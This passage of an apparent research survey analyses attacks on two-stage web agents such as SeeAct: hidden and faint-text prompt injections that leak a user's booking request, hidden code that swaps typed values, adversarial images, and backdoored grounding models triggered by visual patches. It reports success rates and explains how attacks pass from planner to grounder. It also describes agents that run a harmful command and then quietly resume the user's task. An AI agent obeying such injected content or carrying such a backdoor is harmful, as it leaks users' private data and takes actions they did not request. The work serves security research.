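However, the comparison does not completely isolate the planner, because SeeAct gives the screenshot to both stages. Under Relaxed-EIA, the grounder therefore also receives the faint text. The planner may have changed the value, or the instruction may have influenced the grounder more once it appeared on screen as well as in the code. Researchers could test this by giving the altered screenshot to one stage at a time. If the planner's description carries the attack, the full request should leak when only the planner receives the faint text and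 stay private when only the grounder does.

### The cost of being visible

A person watching the page might notice text at 20% opacity. Dai and colleagues criticise EIA for this, describing it as an attack that lays conspicuous text over a website and depends on the agent's ability to read it. Their criticism applies to Relaxed-EIA but not to the original attack, whose text never appears on screen.

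Liao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the faint text at the bottom of the page, where a user who does not scroll down would miss it. An agent might miss it too. In some of Zheng and colleagues' tests on live websites, the planner received only the part of the page in view, so it would not have received text further down until the agent scrolled. The attack also worked most consistently near the real field, where the user is most likely to be looking.

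Later studies differ on how faint the text can be. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of phone agents, reports that vision models reliably read text at 3% opacity, which people could not distinguish from the normal screen. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), which embedded instructions in pictures, found that very low-contrast text often failed against models whose inner workings the attacker could not inspect. The studies used different models and ways of adding text, so they do not establish a general threshold. If the phone result extends to web pages, though, 20% opacity is more than an attacker would need today, and a user watching the screen offers less protection than Liao and colleagues' screenshots suggest.

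Warnings in the system prompt did not reduce the leaks under Relaxed-EIA. This is unsurprising, because the warnings told the agent to rely on the screenshot, which now contained the attacker's text.

### AdvAgent changes the value without changing the picture

Hidden code can change the value an agent types, so the grounder does not always follow the planner. *AdvWeb* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, October 2024) shows this with an attack that alters the code of web pages so that SeeAct performs the right operation on the right element but types a value chosen by the attacker. In the paper's examples, a user who asks to buy Microsoft shares gets NVIDIA shares, and a search for the side effects of Tylenol becomes a search about aspirin. The team, which included several of the researchers behind EIA, later renamed the attack AdvAgent and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

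AdvAgent uses a language model to write the hidden text. Xu and colleagues trained that model on records of which texts had and had not fooled SeeAct. They required the page to look exactly the same after the attack, φ(*h*\*) = φ(*h*), and placed the text in parts of the code that the browser does not draw, so the planner received the same screenshot as on a clean page. Each test covered a single step, so the attack could not have reached the planner through an earlier action.

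The released code supports this reading. In the copy on uithub, a site that displays code repositories as plain text, the model receives the HTML only with the grounding prompt, as in the original SeeAct. AdvAgent's hidden text could therefore affect only the grounder, at least with GPT-4V. This conclusion is based on the experiment's setup, because Xu and colleagues do not report what the planner wrote.

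The team used 440 tasks from Mind2Web in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, and reserved 200 of them for testing. An attack counted as successful only if the element, the operation and the value all matched the attacker's target exactly. The experiments in the last three rows of the table started from attacks that had already succeeded against GPT-4V.

| Test of AdvAgent on SeeAct | Attack success rate |
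|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 97.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a different target value swapped in | 98.5% |
| GPT-4V, with the text moved from after the element to before it | 71.0% |
| Text that fooled GPT-4V, used on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.0% |

The Gemini result is weaker evidence about the two stages. Xu and colleagues may have used the merged, single-turn prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for an earlier Gemini model. If so, Gemini received the hidden text before it had written any description, and there was no separate planning stage for the text to override.

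The 97.5% for GPT-4V may not apply to all Mind2Web steps. AdvAgent's measure requires the agent to find the correct element, yet SeeAct ordinarily got only 33% to 42% of Mind2Web steps right with the same grounding method. Either the hidden text helped the agent find the element, or the tests used steps that the agent could already do. The repository contains data files with "correct" in their names, which suggests the second. If so, AdvAgent changed the value in nearly all the steps that SeeAct would otherwise have completed correctly.

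### How far AdvAgent weakens the explanation

AdvAgent shows that SeeAct's grounder does not always follow the planner. Given an unchanged screenshot, the planner would normally have described typing "Microsoft", but the grounder typed "NVIDIA". Liao and colleagues' explanation can therefore hold only for the hidden instructions they tried.

The wording of those instructions probably mattered a great deal. Liao and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, while Xu and colleagues trained a model to find wording that worked. Training only on successful texts gave an average success rate of 69.5%, and adding unsuccessful ones raised it to 97.5%. In some of their examples, changing a single word turned a failed attack into a successful one. The failure of one handwritten instruction is therefore weak evidence that a trained one would also fail.

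AdvAgent's attack also required less of the grounder. Its text sat on the element that the planner had already described, so it did not have to draw the grounder to another field. It presented the new value as a correction to the user's task, which made the change look like part of the current step, whereas Liao and colleagues' instruction called for a separate task. The grounder also only had to copy a short name from the page, while leaking the full request means finding a long text earlier in the conversation and reproducing it almost word for word.

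The grounder may also never have received Liao and colleagues' whole instruction. The AdvAgent repository includes a routine from SeeAct that shortens each element before the grounder reads it, by default to five words per attribute and ten words per option. If Liao and colleagues used the same limits, their long instruction for the full request would have lost its end, while the much shorter one for a single item would have stayed mostly intact. Under Relaxed-EIA, the planner would still have read the long version in the screenshot. Shortening the instruction would therefore produce the same pattern of results as a grounder that follows the planner. AdvAgent's examples are longer than five words and name the target value at the end, so its tests cannot have applied the attribute limit.

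Neither team tested a trained hidden instruction to disclose the full request. AdvAgent replaces a value with the attacker's text rather than disclosing the user's, so it does not prove that invisible code can extract the request. But it removes the main reason to expect the grounder to refuse. The grounder has the request and writes the value, and hidden text can make it depart from the planner's description.

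Changing a value can also harm privacy. If hidden text made the agent enter the attacker's email address in the airline's real form, the airline would send the attacker the booking confirmation, which contains the passenger's name, route and date. The attacker would then have much of the full request without the agent typing it out.

For the flight booking, the table below separates limits that a design enforces from limits that researchers have only observed. The last two rows assume a grounder that receives the page and the planner's final description, but not the task or past actions.

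| Channel attacked | Stage affected | What can leak | Is the limit enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible field (EIA) | Grounder | The email address; the full request leaked in 0% of trials | No, only observed: the grounder has the full request |
| Faint visible text (Relaxed-EIA) | Planner, then grounder | The full request, in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V | No, only observed: most attempts failed |
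| Hidden text on the real field (AdvAgent) | Grounder | Nothing directly, but the agent types the attacker's value | No: the value changed in 97.5% of tests with GPT-4V |
| Invisible field, isolated grounder | Grounder | The email address | Yes, while the planner's description is clean |
| Faint visible text, isolated grounder | Planner, then grounder | The full request, if the planner writes it into the description | No |

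## Attacks on planning through images, and how much survives grounding

AdvAgent changed what SeeAct typed without changing the picture its planner received. Attacks through images instead alter the screenshot so that the planner describes the wrong action, and they usually rely on the grounder to carry it out. Relaxed-EIA did this with faint words. An attacker can also change a photograph's colours too slightly for a person to notice but enough that a vision model responds as if the photograph contained an instruction. The harm from these attacks depends on how many of the corrupted plans end in a click.

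### Tracing an attack through an agent

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, proposed a way to follow an attack from one component to the next, which they call Agent Robustness Evaluation. It treats an agent as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a model that writes captions for pictures, and each edge carries the output of one component to another. Every edge *e* has a weight:

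λ(*e*) = E[AdvIn(*c*)]

Here *c* is the output sent along the edge. AdvIn(*c*) is the tightest upper bound on the attacker's chance of success once that output has been sent, if the attacker doesn't interfere with anything downstream. The weight is the average of this bound over many runs. On a website that always responds the same way, AdvIn(*c*) is either 0 or 1, so the weight is the share of outputs that could still lead to the attacker's goal.

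Wu and colleagues give the example of a captioning model that passes its captions to the model that chooses actions. Suppose 80% of the captions direct the second model toward the attacker's goal, and it follows half of those. The edge between the two models has a weight of 0.8, because a model that followed all of them would reach the attacker's goal 80% of the time. The edge leaving the second model has a weight of 0.4, because only 40% of its actions serve the attacker, whatever happens afterwards. A component that lowers the weight in this way makes the agent more robust.

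Wu and colleagues did not test an agent with a separate grounder, but the same accounting works for one. Let λ₁ be the share of the planner's descriptions that serve the attacker, and λ₂ the share of executed actions that do. Then:

λ₂ = *s*λ₁ + *r*(1 − λ₁)

The survival rate *s* is the chance that the grounder carries out a hostile description. The other term, *r*, is the chance that the grounder does what the attacker wants when the description is clean. The success of EIA and AdvAgent depends on *r*, while the success of image attacks on the planner depends mainly on *s*. In the caption example, *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.

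Edge weights describe actions and have little to do with secrecy, so a low weight is no evidence that the full request is safe. In the study, the attacker tries either to mislead the agent about a product, such as its price, or to make it do something, such as add an item to the basket. None of the goal templates involves obtaining the user's private data. In the flight booking, an edge that carries the passenger's email address and travel dates to the grounder could have a weight of zero, as long as nothing on it steers the agent towards the attacker's goal.

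### An extra component can help or harm

To measure the weights, Wu and colleagues wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a set of shopping, classified-advert and forum sites built for testing agents. In the image attacks, the attacker is an ordinary seller who can alter one product photo. The photo fills less than 5% of the screenshot, and the attacker can change each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 256. The team kept only tasks that a good agent could complete without an attack, and started each test on the page with the altered content. The results therefore apply to a capable agent that has already reached that content, and they overstate the risk of an average visit to a website.

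The highest success rate was 67%, against a GPT-4V agent that used a small captioning model whose parameters the attacker knew. In the same setup, the success rate against GPT-4o was 31%, although 92% of the captions it received contained the attacker's text. GPT-4o therefore acted on about a third of the hostile captions, a survival rate of roughly 0.34.

Wu and colleagues then added either an evaluator or a value function to the GPT-4o agent. The evaluator is a model that reviews a finished attempt and can reject it with written advice for a second try. The value function scores several proposed actions so that the agent can pick the best.

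| Agent with GPT-4o | Only the action-choosing model attacked | Both attacked | Only the added component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added component | 31% | – | – |
| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| With a value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

Both components helped unless the attack reached them, in which case they did harm. An evaluator that the attack did not reach rejected many of the hostile attempts. When attacked, the evaluator let more of them through, rejected some good attempts, and gave advice that pushed the next attempt towards the attacker's goal.

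The paper gives inconsistent figures for the harm. The abstract reports a relative increase in attack success of 15% for the evaluator and 20% for the value function, but the introduction reports 20% for the evaluator. The results in the table work out to 16% and 23%. These are increases of about 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, few enough that chance may have played some part. The 8% in the last column is stronger evidence that the added component gives attackers a new way in, because an agent whose main model is clean would seldom pursue the attacker's goal by accident.

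SeeAct's grounder receives the same screenshot as the planner, so it is more like an attacked component than a clean one. Adding a second stage that sees the same screenshot does not guarantee that the attack will have less influence on the agent's final action.

### Changing the pixels of a whole page

Single-stage agents are a useful starting point because they have no grounder that could interfere with an attack. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) attacked five such agents, built on open models with 4 billion to 11 billion parameters. The attacker knew the model's parameters, controlled the website and could alter colours anywhere on the visible page, within a limit that researchers generally treat as hard to notice.

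A computer adjusts colours to suit its monitor, so the screenshot the model receives differs slightly from what the browser drew. When Wang and colleagues put older attacks designed for screenshots on the page itself, these adjustments ruined them, and the success rate was zero for all five models. The team trained a small network to imitate the adjustment and used it to allow for the change in advance. Their attack then succeeded in 96% to 98% of tests, compared with at most 34.5% for visible pop-ups with written instructions. A test counted as a success only if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's chosen action.

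This attack on pixels also changes the HTML. According to the first version of the paper, *EnvInjection* (2025), added code draws the altered picture of the page and places the original elements on top of it with zero opacity, so that they still respond to clicks. This makes no difference to an agent that reads only screenshots, but it could matter a good deal for SeeAct. One possible defence against EIA is to filter fully transparent elements out of the grounder's list, and here that filter would remove the page's real buttons.

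The need to edit the page also limits the attack to dishonest site owners and intruders, as with EIA. Wang and colleagues accept that such attackers may not be realistic for highly trusted sites such as Amazon.

### An attack that fits inside an advertisement

Dai and colleagues removed that requirement in *MIRAGE*. Their attacker is an advertiser or merchant on an honest website and controls one picture of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot. The HTML and everything outside the picture stay the same. On the airline's site, a hotel chain might supply the advertisement beside the list of fares. The altered advertisement could lead the planner to write an instruction to click the hotel's booking button, which the grounder would then look for.

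The method uses an image generator to keep the picture looking like an ordinary advertisement, and makes small changes to its darker pixels, where people are less likely to notice them. Both parts depend on the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of a given answer. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's parameters, so the attack suits open models that anyone can download. Preparing one picture took about an hour on average.

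Without that access, most of the advantage disappears. When Dai and colleagues made images using one model and tested them on another, the attack succeeded 10.5% of the time on average. A visible instruction to disregard the earlier context did almost as well, at 9.7%. Against GPT-5.4, the simplest visible instruction succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.4% for MIRAGE.

When Wu and colleagues had no access to any part of the agent, their altered photos worked 10% of the time against GPT-4o, or 19% if GPT-4o also wrote captions for the images. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that images made for one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. An agent built on a well-known open model, or a fine-tuned version of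 one, is therefore much more exposed than an agent whose model the attacker has to guess.

MIRAGE has practical weaknesses too. It succeeds less often when the agent uses a different screen resolution. Dai and colleagues expect that preparing the picture for several resolutions would solve this, but they did not test it. The changes to the picture can also be obvious on plain, light backgrounds.

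In one study, 30 participants compared pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from another attack, and picked the one that looked malicious. According to the paper's table, they chose MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. Most of the other screenshots had text pasted over the page, which made them easy to spot, and the study does not show how many people would notice a MIRAGE picture on its own.

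### How many corrupted plans reach the browser

Dai and colleagues scored SeeAct after each of its two stages, so we can calculate what share of successful attacks on planning survive grounding. They used 163 tasks from Mind2Web that called for a click or a selection from a menu. They did not test whether an image can make the planner write out the user's full request.

An attack succeeds on the planning score if a sentence in the planner's answer is very similar to the attacker's target, or if the answer names the target action and page element. It succeeds on the score for both stages only if the grounder outputs exactly that action and element. Dividing the score for both stages by the planning score gives an estimate of *s*. Each cell below shows the planning score, the score for both stages and, in brackets, the survival rate.

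| Attack on SeeAct | LLaVA-1.6 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible instruction | 16.0% → 6.0% (38%) | 22.7% → 8.6% (38%) | 21.5% → 3.7% (17%) | 19.6% → 16.0% (82%) |
| Visible instruction to ignore context | 17.2% → 4.9% (28%) | 20.2% → 7.9% (39%) | 23.9% → 4.3% (18%) | 35.6% → 27.0% (76%) |
| Pop-up window | 29.4% → 6.7% (23%) | 23.3% → 8.1% (35%) | 15.3% → 3.7% (24%) | 16.6% → 9.8% (59%) |
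| WebInject | 79.1% → 75.4% (95%) | 34.4% → 18.4% (53%) | 81.6% → 17.2% (21%) | 59.5% → 41.7% (70%) |
| MIRAGE | 95.7% → 90.4% (94%) | 95.0% → 70.2% (74%) | 98.3% → 97.2% (99%) | 97.1% → 95.6% (98%) |

The table leaves out the paper's scores for EIA, because that test had no false field and so did not measure EIA.

With Phi-4, grounding stopped almost four fifths of the plans corrupted by WebInject but almost none of those corrupted by MIRAGE. Phi-4 found the attacker's elements nearly every time under MIRAGE, so a general weakness at finding them can't alone explain the WebInject result. Whether a corrupted plan survives grounding therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, and a grounder that stops most plans corrupted by one attack may not protect against another at all.

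Dai and colleagues do not explain the difference. MIRAGE may produce clearer descriptions, which are easier to match to an element. Although the team aimed the attack only at the planner, the picture may also influence the grounder directly, as the faint text in Relaxed-EIA may have done. The survival rate combines the two effects.

The scoring also affects these survival rates. If a planner writes a sentence that resembles the target but names a slightly different button, the attack counts as a success at the first stage and a failure at the second, even if the grounder does exactly what the planner described. Dai and colleagues chose their similarity threshold partly because it kept the two scores close together, so a different threshold would have given different survival rates.

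Grounders also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on clean pages, SeeAct's multiple-choice grounding completed only about half to two thirds as many steps as human grounding did. The comparison with MIRAGE is rough because the models and tasks were different, but ordinary errors could easily explain why only 74% of MIRAGE's plans survived grounding with Llama. Showing that a grounder resists hostile plans would require comparing how often those plans survive with how often harmless ones do, and Dai and colleagues do not report the rate for harmless plans.

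The WebInject row needs extra caution because Dai and colleagues had to rebuild the attack themselves. The original worked 97% of the time on a single-stage agent with Llama 3.2, whereas the rebuilt version corrupted only 34.4% of SeeAct's plans with the same model. The original also aimed for a short command with coordinates, while the rebuilt version aimed for a description in words. The row may therefore understate what the original attack could do to a two-stage agent.

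### Does a single-stage agent do worse?

Dai and colleagues ran the same attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using a browser plug-in that predicts each action in one stage. This setup used the same Qwen2.5-VL model as one of the SeeAct agents.

| Attack with Qwen2.5-VL | SeeAct, planning only | SeeAct, both stages | OpenClaw, single stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible instruction | 19.6% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
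| Visible instruction to ignore context | 35.6% | 27.0% | 44.2% |
| Pop-up window | 16.6% | 9.8% | 25.2% |
| WebInject | 59.5% | 41.7% | 25.8% |
| MIRAGE | 97.1% | 95.6% | 98.5% |

The attacks with visible text succeeded considerably more often against OpenClaw, a single-stage agent, than against SeeAct. The lack of a separate grounding stage can't explain the whole difference, because OpenClaw's rates were also higher than those for SeeAct's planner alone, before grounding could have stopped anything. At least part of the difference must come from something else, such as the agents' prompts or how they present the page to the model. WebInject, by contrast, did worse against OpenClaw. For MIRAGE, the strongest attack, the gap between the two designs is about five tasks out of 163.

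These results do not show that either design is safer against attacks through images. A fair test would use the same model and prompts for both designs and change only whether the model grounds its action in a separate step.

### Corrupted reasoning that never becomes an action

An attack on a single-stage agent can change its written reasoning without changing its action. Studies of single-stage agents cannot measure the effect of a separate grounder, but they help explain where attacks fail.

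Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the browser clicked the attacker's item. Their attack, WebMIRAGE, is unrelated to MIRAGE. Like Wu and colleagues, they let the attacker alter one picture on the page, such as a product photo. They analysed SeeAct's output as one answer containing a short rationale and a command. Ordinary code extracts the command and discards the rest. An older attack, adapted to change only the rationale, produced the attacker's click in 14.5% of tasks, while WebMIRAGE, which targets the command, did so in 90.0%.

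Han and colleagues do not report how often the older attack changed the rationale, so we cannot calculate how many changed rationales survived grounding or conclude that SeeAct's reasoning has little influence on what it does. The two attacks also differed in other ways. In a separate comparison, the team aimed WebMIRAGE at the whole answer, including the command, and kept the rest of the attack the same. It still succeeded 74.5% of the time, so aiming only at the part of the answer that the software uses accounts for about 15 points of the difference.

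Much of the rest probably comes from how WebMIRAGE handles labels. These agents give each clickable element a label, such as a letter, which can change whenever the page loads. A picture that makes the model answer "C" therefore fails if the seller's product is now labeled "E". WebMIRAGE tunes its picture on many rearranged versions of the page, without changing the model, so that the model answers with whichever label the product currently has. When the layout changed, the success rate of the attack on the rationale fell to between 0% and 5.5%, while WebMIRAGE's fell by no more than about 8 points.

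Han and colleagues also tried replacing the labels with random codes at every step. This cut WebMIRAGE's success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the models' success rate on tasks without an attack also fell, from 100% to 15.9%. The attack succeeded less often because the models could rarely name any element correctly, including the attacker's.

Once SeeAct had clicked the attacker's item, it usually went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider. It did so in 86.9% of tasks, only about three points below the click rate. Most of the remaining failures came from outside obstacles such as login pages and blocking pop-ups. The agent seldom detected later that it had picked the wrong product.

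Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested attacks on agents that operate a whole computer. They used a picture on a web page to try to make the agent open a terminal and run a harmful command, such as one that copies a private file. They measured success at three points: whether the model produced the target text, whether the agent's software recognised it as the intended action, and whether the computer's files or services changed. They tested each model on 120 cases.

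| Model | Target text | Recognised action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

More than half of the cases with the right text led to a recognised action, and 43% of the recognised actions had a real effect. The first drop partly reflects a change in test conditions. Liu and colleagues measured the text on saved screenshots and the other two outcomes on live pages, where small differences in display can disrupt the attack image. The attack was also highly sensitive to position. It worked in 11 of 12 trials at the spot the team had prepared it for and in none of 96 trials at eight other spots.

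Most of the failed attacks that Liu and colleagues describe failed because the model made a mistake, such as producing a malformed command, clicking in the wrong place or typing into the wrong window. UI-TARS always produced the attacker's text on saved screenshots but never caused harm, mainly because it clicked badly and drifted off task. A version better at operating a computer might well have been more dangerous. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the harmful command and then returned to the user's task, so the user might not have noticed a problem.

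*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that models also stop on purpose. The study tested nine models against six kinds of attack and scored the agent's first reasoning, its behaviour and the final outcome. With GPT-5, pop-up attacks scored 96.67% at all three stages (29 of 30 scenarios), so when the model went along with the pop-up in its reasoning, it also completed the harmful action. By contrast, instructions hidden in the page's text affected GLM-4.5V's reasoning in 40% of scenarios but achieved the attack's goal in only 16.67%. For Aguvis, the rate fell from 53.33% to zero.

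Ying and colleagues report that agents often made a harmful plan and then halted at a safety-critical step, sometimes after recognising the danger. Halting deliberately would be a real defence, though it would depend on the same model that wrote the plan. The scores alone don't show whether an agent stopped deliberately or made a mistake. Aguvis lost many hostile commands through formatting errors in Liu and colleagues' tests, and similar errors could have contributed to its score of zero in Ying and colleagues' tests. The first score, for reasoning, is also less certain than the last, which Ying and colleagues took from the websites' own records. GPT-4o judged the reasoning and agreed with human experts in 85.5% of the cases they checked.

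In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish agents that refuse an attack from agents that try to comply but miss the target. In one of their desktop tests, a forged dialog asked the agent to authorise access to a database. The model wrote that it would click the authorise button, then gave coordinates outside it. An ordinary success rate would count this as a failed attack, even though the model had accepted the false instruction.

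Cui and colleagues therefore report a second rate, which also includes cases where the attack changed the model's intention or disrupted the user's task without hitting the target. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, the attack hit its target in 42.58% of cases, and the broader rate was 78.95%. The difference includes abandoned tasks and unusable answers as well as missed clicks. Some of these agents were also prompted to handle dialogs without asking, which probably made them more compliant. Even so, a researcher who counted only clicks would have greatly overestimated how often the model resisted.

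### When grounding stops a harmful plan

A grounder can stop a plan because it finds no suitable element, makes a mistake, or detects that the plan does not serve the user. SeeAct is designed to allow the first, since its multiple-choice list includes an option for when no element matches the description. If an advertisement led the planner to describe a button that existed only as part of the picture, an accurate grounder would choose that option and click nothing.

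UGround has no such list, so it would probably return a point inside the advertisement, where the button appears to be. Advertisements are usually links, so the click could still take the agent to the attacker's site.

Nothing obvious would make either grounder reject a description of a real element. Suppose the altered picture leads the planner to choose the airline's most expensive fare. The description matches that fare's ordinary button, so an accurate grounder clicks it. UGround behaved the same way in SeeAct-V when it followed mistaken descriptions with no attacker involved.

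Protection that relies on grounding errors also weakens as grounders improve. An agent that finds the right button more often for its user will find it more often for an attacker who controls the plan. The low survival rates in these studies come largely from small open models, so they do not reliably predict how many attacks would survive a stronger grounder.

Recognising that a plan is harmful requires knowing what the user wanted. SeeAct's grounder receives the full request and could check the plan against the user's request for the cheapest fare, but it is prompted only to choose the element that matches the description. UGround never receives the request, so it cannot make this check. Withholding the request prevents the grounder from leaking it, but another part of the agent must then detect when the planner has been misled.

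## Attacks on the grounding model and on the moment before the click

SeeAct used one general model for both planning and grounding, so an attacker who wanted to misdirect its clicks usually had to change a page. Specialist grounding models such as UGround, which other developers can build into their own agents, gave attackers another option. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could corrupt such a model's training and so influence an agent later built with it.

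Few developers repeat the training themselves. OS-Atlas, an open grounding model, took 17 hours to train on 32 processors with 80 GB of memory each, according to Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Ghost Hand*. In September 2025, they found about 3,300 downloads of OS-Atlas and 106,000 of UI-TARS-1.5. Developers also build new models from existing ones. The grounding model GTA1 builds on UI-TARS-1.5, which builds on Qwen2.5-VL, according to Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*. A backdoor in one model could therefore pass to the models built on it.

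### A trigger that overrides the description

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor of this kind. Their attacker has no access to the model and only inserts altered examples into the training data. Each altered example has a small patch of visual noise at a random place on the screenshot. The description still names the original element, but the recorded answer is the position of the patch. The model learns to ignore the description whenever the patch appears.

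A normal grounder computes (*x*, *y*) = *g*(*i*, ẽ). The poisoned version, *g*′, behaves almost the same way on ordinary screenshots. When the screenshot contains the patch δ, however:

*g*′(*i* ⊕ δ, ẽ) = position of δ, whatever ẽ describes

The attacker then has to get the patch onto a page, for instance inside a product picture, a profile photo or a video thumbnail. In one example, the patch sits on the "Accept All" button of a cookie notice, and the agent clicks the button although the user only asked it to search for a MacBook. The patch can be too faint for a person to see.

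Ye and colleagues normally poisoned 10% of the examples, though 5% was enough for a success rate of nearly 90% in one test. They used Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the two-stage test, they followed the SeeAct-V design with GPT-4o as planner and used OmniACT, a set of web and desktop tasks. For the single-stage tests, they trained the poisoned models further on clean examples of phone and web tasks.

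The table compares normally trained models with models whose components were all trained on the poisoned data. The first row gives accuracy without the patch, and the other rows show how often the model clicked the patch when it was present.

| Test | 2B, normal | 2B, poisoned | 7B, normal | 7B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct element, no patch | 71% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Patch clicked, grounding alone | 3% | 94% | 2% | 95% |
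| Patch clicked, GPT-4o planner, web | 9% | 82% | 7% | 88% |
| Patch clicked, GPT-4o planner, desktop | 5% | 39% | 6% | 42% |
| Patch clicked, single-stage, web | 4–6% | 91–94% | 6% | 97–98% |
| Patch clicked, single-stage, phone | 0–3% | 73–75% | 1–3% | 86–91% |

A developer who tested a poisoned model on ordinary screenshots would probably notice nothing. With GPT-4o as planner, the score on clean tasks also changed by less than one point. GPT-4o's descriptions gave little protection on the web, because the grounder stopped using them once the patch appeared. This backdoor raises *r* in the equation for how attacks pass through grounding, where *r* is the chance that the grounder produces the output the attacker wants when the description is clean.

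Ye and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower desktop rates to image resolution. OmniACT's desktop screenshots have a much higher resolution, and a model shrinks large images before processing them, which distorts the patch. Unfamiliarity with desktops cannot explain the lower rates. Although the backdoor was trained on web and phone screens, the same models clicked the patch on 97% to 98% of desktop screens when grounding was tested alone, more often than on web pages.

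The single-stage agents did worse than the two-stage agents on web tasks, but the two groups were tested on different datasets, so the comparison does not show that a separate planner helps.

### Why clean training may not remove it

Further training on clean data before the model is used can weaken a backdoor, but its effect depends on which part of the model learned the backdoor. A vision-language model has a vision component, which processes the image, and a language component, which writes the answer. When only the language component had learned from poisoned data, further training on clean data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 40%, but even clean data equal to 50% of the original set had little effect when the vision component had learned the backdoor.

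These results suggest that a developer who trains on outside data could reduce the risk, but not remove most of it, by keeping a trusted vision component fixed. Ye and colleagues did not test this as a defence. In the two-stage web test, backdoors in the language component alone worked 38% of the time with the smaller model and 57% with the larger one, compared with 82% and 88% when the whole model was poisoned.

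Ye and colleagues also suggest filtering screenshots for suspicious patches and monitoring agents for clicks in unexpected places. They expect both to be difficult because a trigger could look like an ordinary icon and its effects could unfold over several steps.

### Backdoors in whole agents

Other researchers have planted backdoors in models that run a phone by themselves. Cheng and colleagues' AgentGhost activates only when a certain kind of user request coincides with a condition in the session, such as a particular earlier action. The agent then takes one extra harmful step, for example leaking private data through a background command, before finishing the user's task. The attack succeeded up to 99.7% of the time and reduced normal performance by only 1%. A defence designed for it cut the success rate to 22.1%.

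*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the app icons in phone notifications as triggers. An attacker who knows the victim's contact details can send ordinary messages through different apps, and each app's icon makes the agent perform a different action. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across ten phone operations, and eight existing defences failed to stop it.

These backdoors can do more than VisualTrap, which corrupts a separate grounder that can only choose a point on the screen. The models they corrupt also choose the operation and write the text, so a backdoored model can open a phishing site or declare an unfinished task complete.

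### What a grounder can leak through coordinates

Ye and colleagues measured where the model clicked, not whether private data reached an attacker. What their backdoor could leak is therefore a matter of reasoning from the interface. In their two-stage design, the planner supplies the operation and the grounder supplies the point. If the planner also supplies the text, as in SeeAct-V, the executed action is:

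(*g*′(*i* ⊕ δ, ẽ), õ, ṽ)

At the email step of the flight booking, õ is "type" and ṽ is the passenger's email address. The grounder can only change where the agent types the address. It cannot replace the address with one chosen by the attacker or with the full request, which it never receives. If the patch lies inside a text field that the attacker can read, the agent types the address there and discloses it to the attacker.

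A poisoned picture alone could not collect the email address, because a picture can't receive typed text. If a hotel advertisement beside the booking form contained the patch, the agent would click the advertisement and probably open the hotel's site. To collect the address, the attacker would need a text field, perhaps in a form that the airline embeds from another company, or control of the page itself. Someone who controls the page can read the real email field anyway, as with EIA. For an ordinary advertiser or seller, redirecting a click is a more realistic goal than stealing text.

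The grounder never receives the request, but it does receive everything shown in the screenshot, including the route and date already on the form. VisualTrap does not exploit this, but in theory a more elaborate backdoor could encode such details in the exact pixel it clicks. One point on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels carries at most log₂(1,920 × 1,080) ≈ 21 bits, which is enough for a travel date but far too little for most email addresses. The attacker would also have to record the position of the click.

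### Moving the click by changing the image

An attacker can also try to mislead an unpoisoned grounding model. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, slightly altered screenshots to make the model click a tiny area in the top left corner. At high resolution, this worked 9.9% of the time with UGround and 0.4% with OS-Atlas. At low resolution, the rate for UGround rose to 23.3%.

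A newer attack, presented in *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026), does much better. Grounding models write coordinates one digit at a time, and the paper expresses them on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Changing 450 to 550 moves the click by a tenth of the screen, while changing it to 451 hardly matters. Unlike earlier attacks, this one takes into account how far each digit moves the click. Ran and Zhao compared it with older methods on the same tasks.

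| Result of the attack | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| Click misses the right element, MissClick | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| Click misses the right element, best older method | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Click hits the attacker's chosen element, MissClick | 44.9% | 62.7% |
| Click hits the attacker's chosen element, best older method | 13.1% | 15.6% |

In one example, the click moves from a quantity field to the checkout button. Ran and Zhao's attacker knows the model's parameters, changes the screenshot directly and tailors the change to one known instruction. Knowing the parameters is realistic for a public model such as UGround, but a website cannot edit the screenshot that an agent takes. The WebInject study found that attacks designed for screenshots can fail on the page itself. The attacker would also have to predict how the planner would word its description. MissClick's rates are therefore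 probably higher than a web page could achieve.

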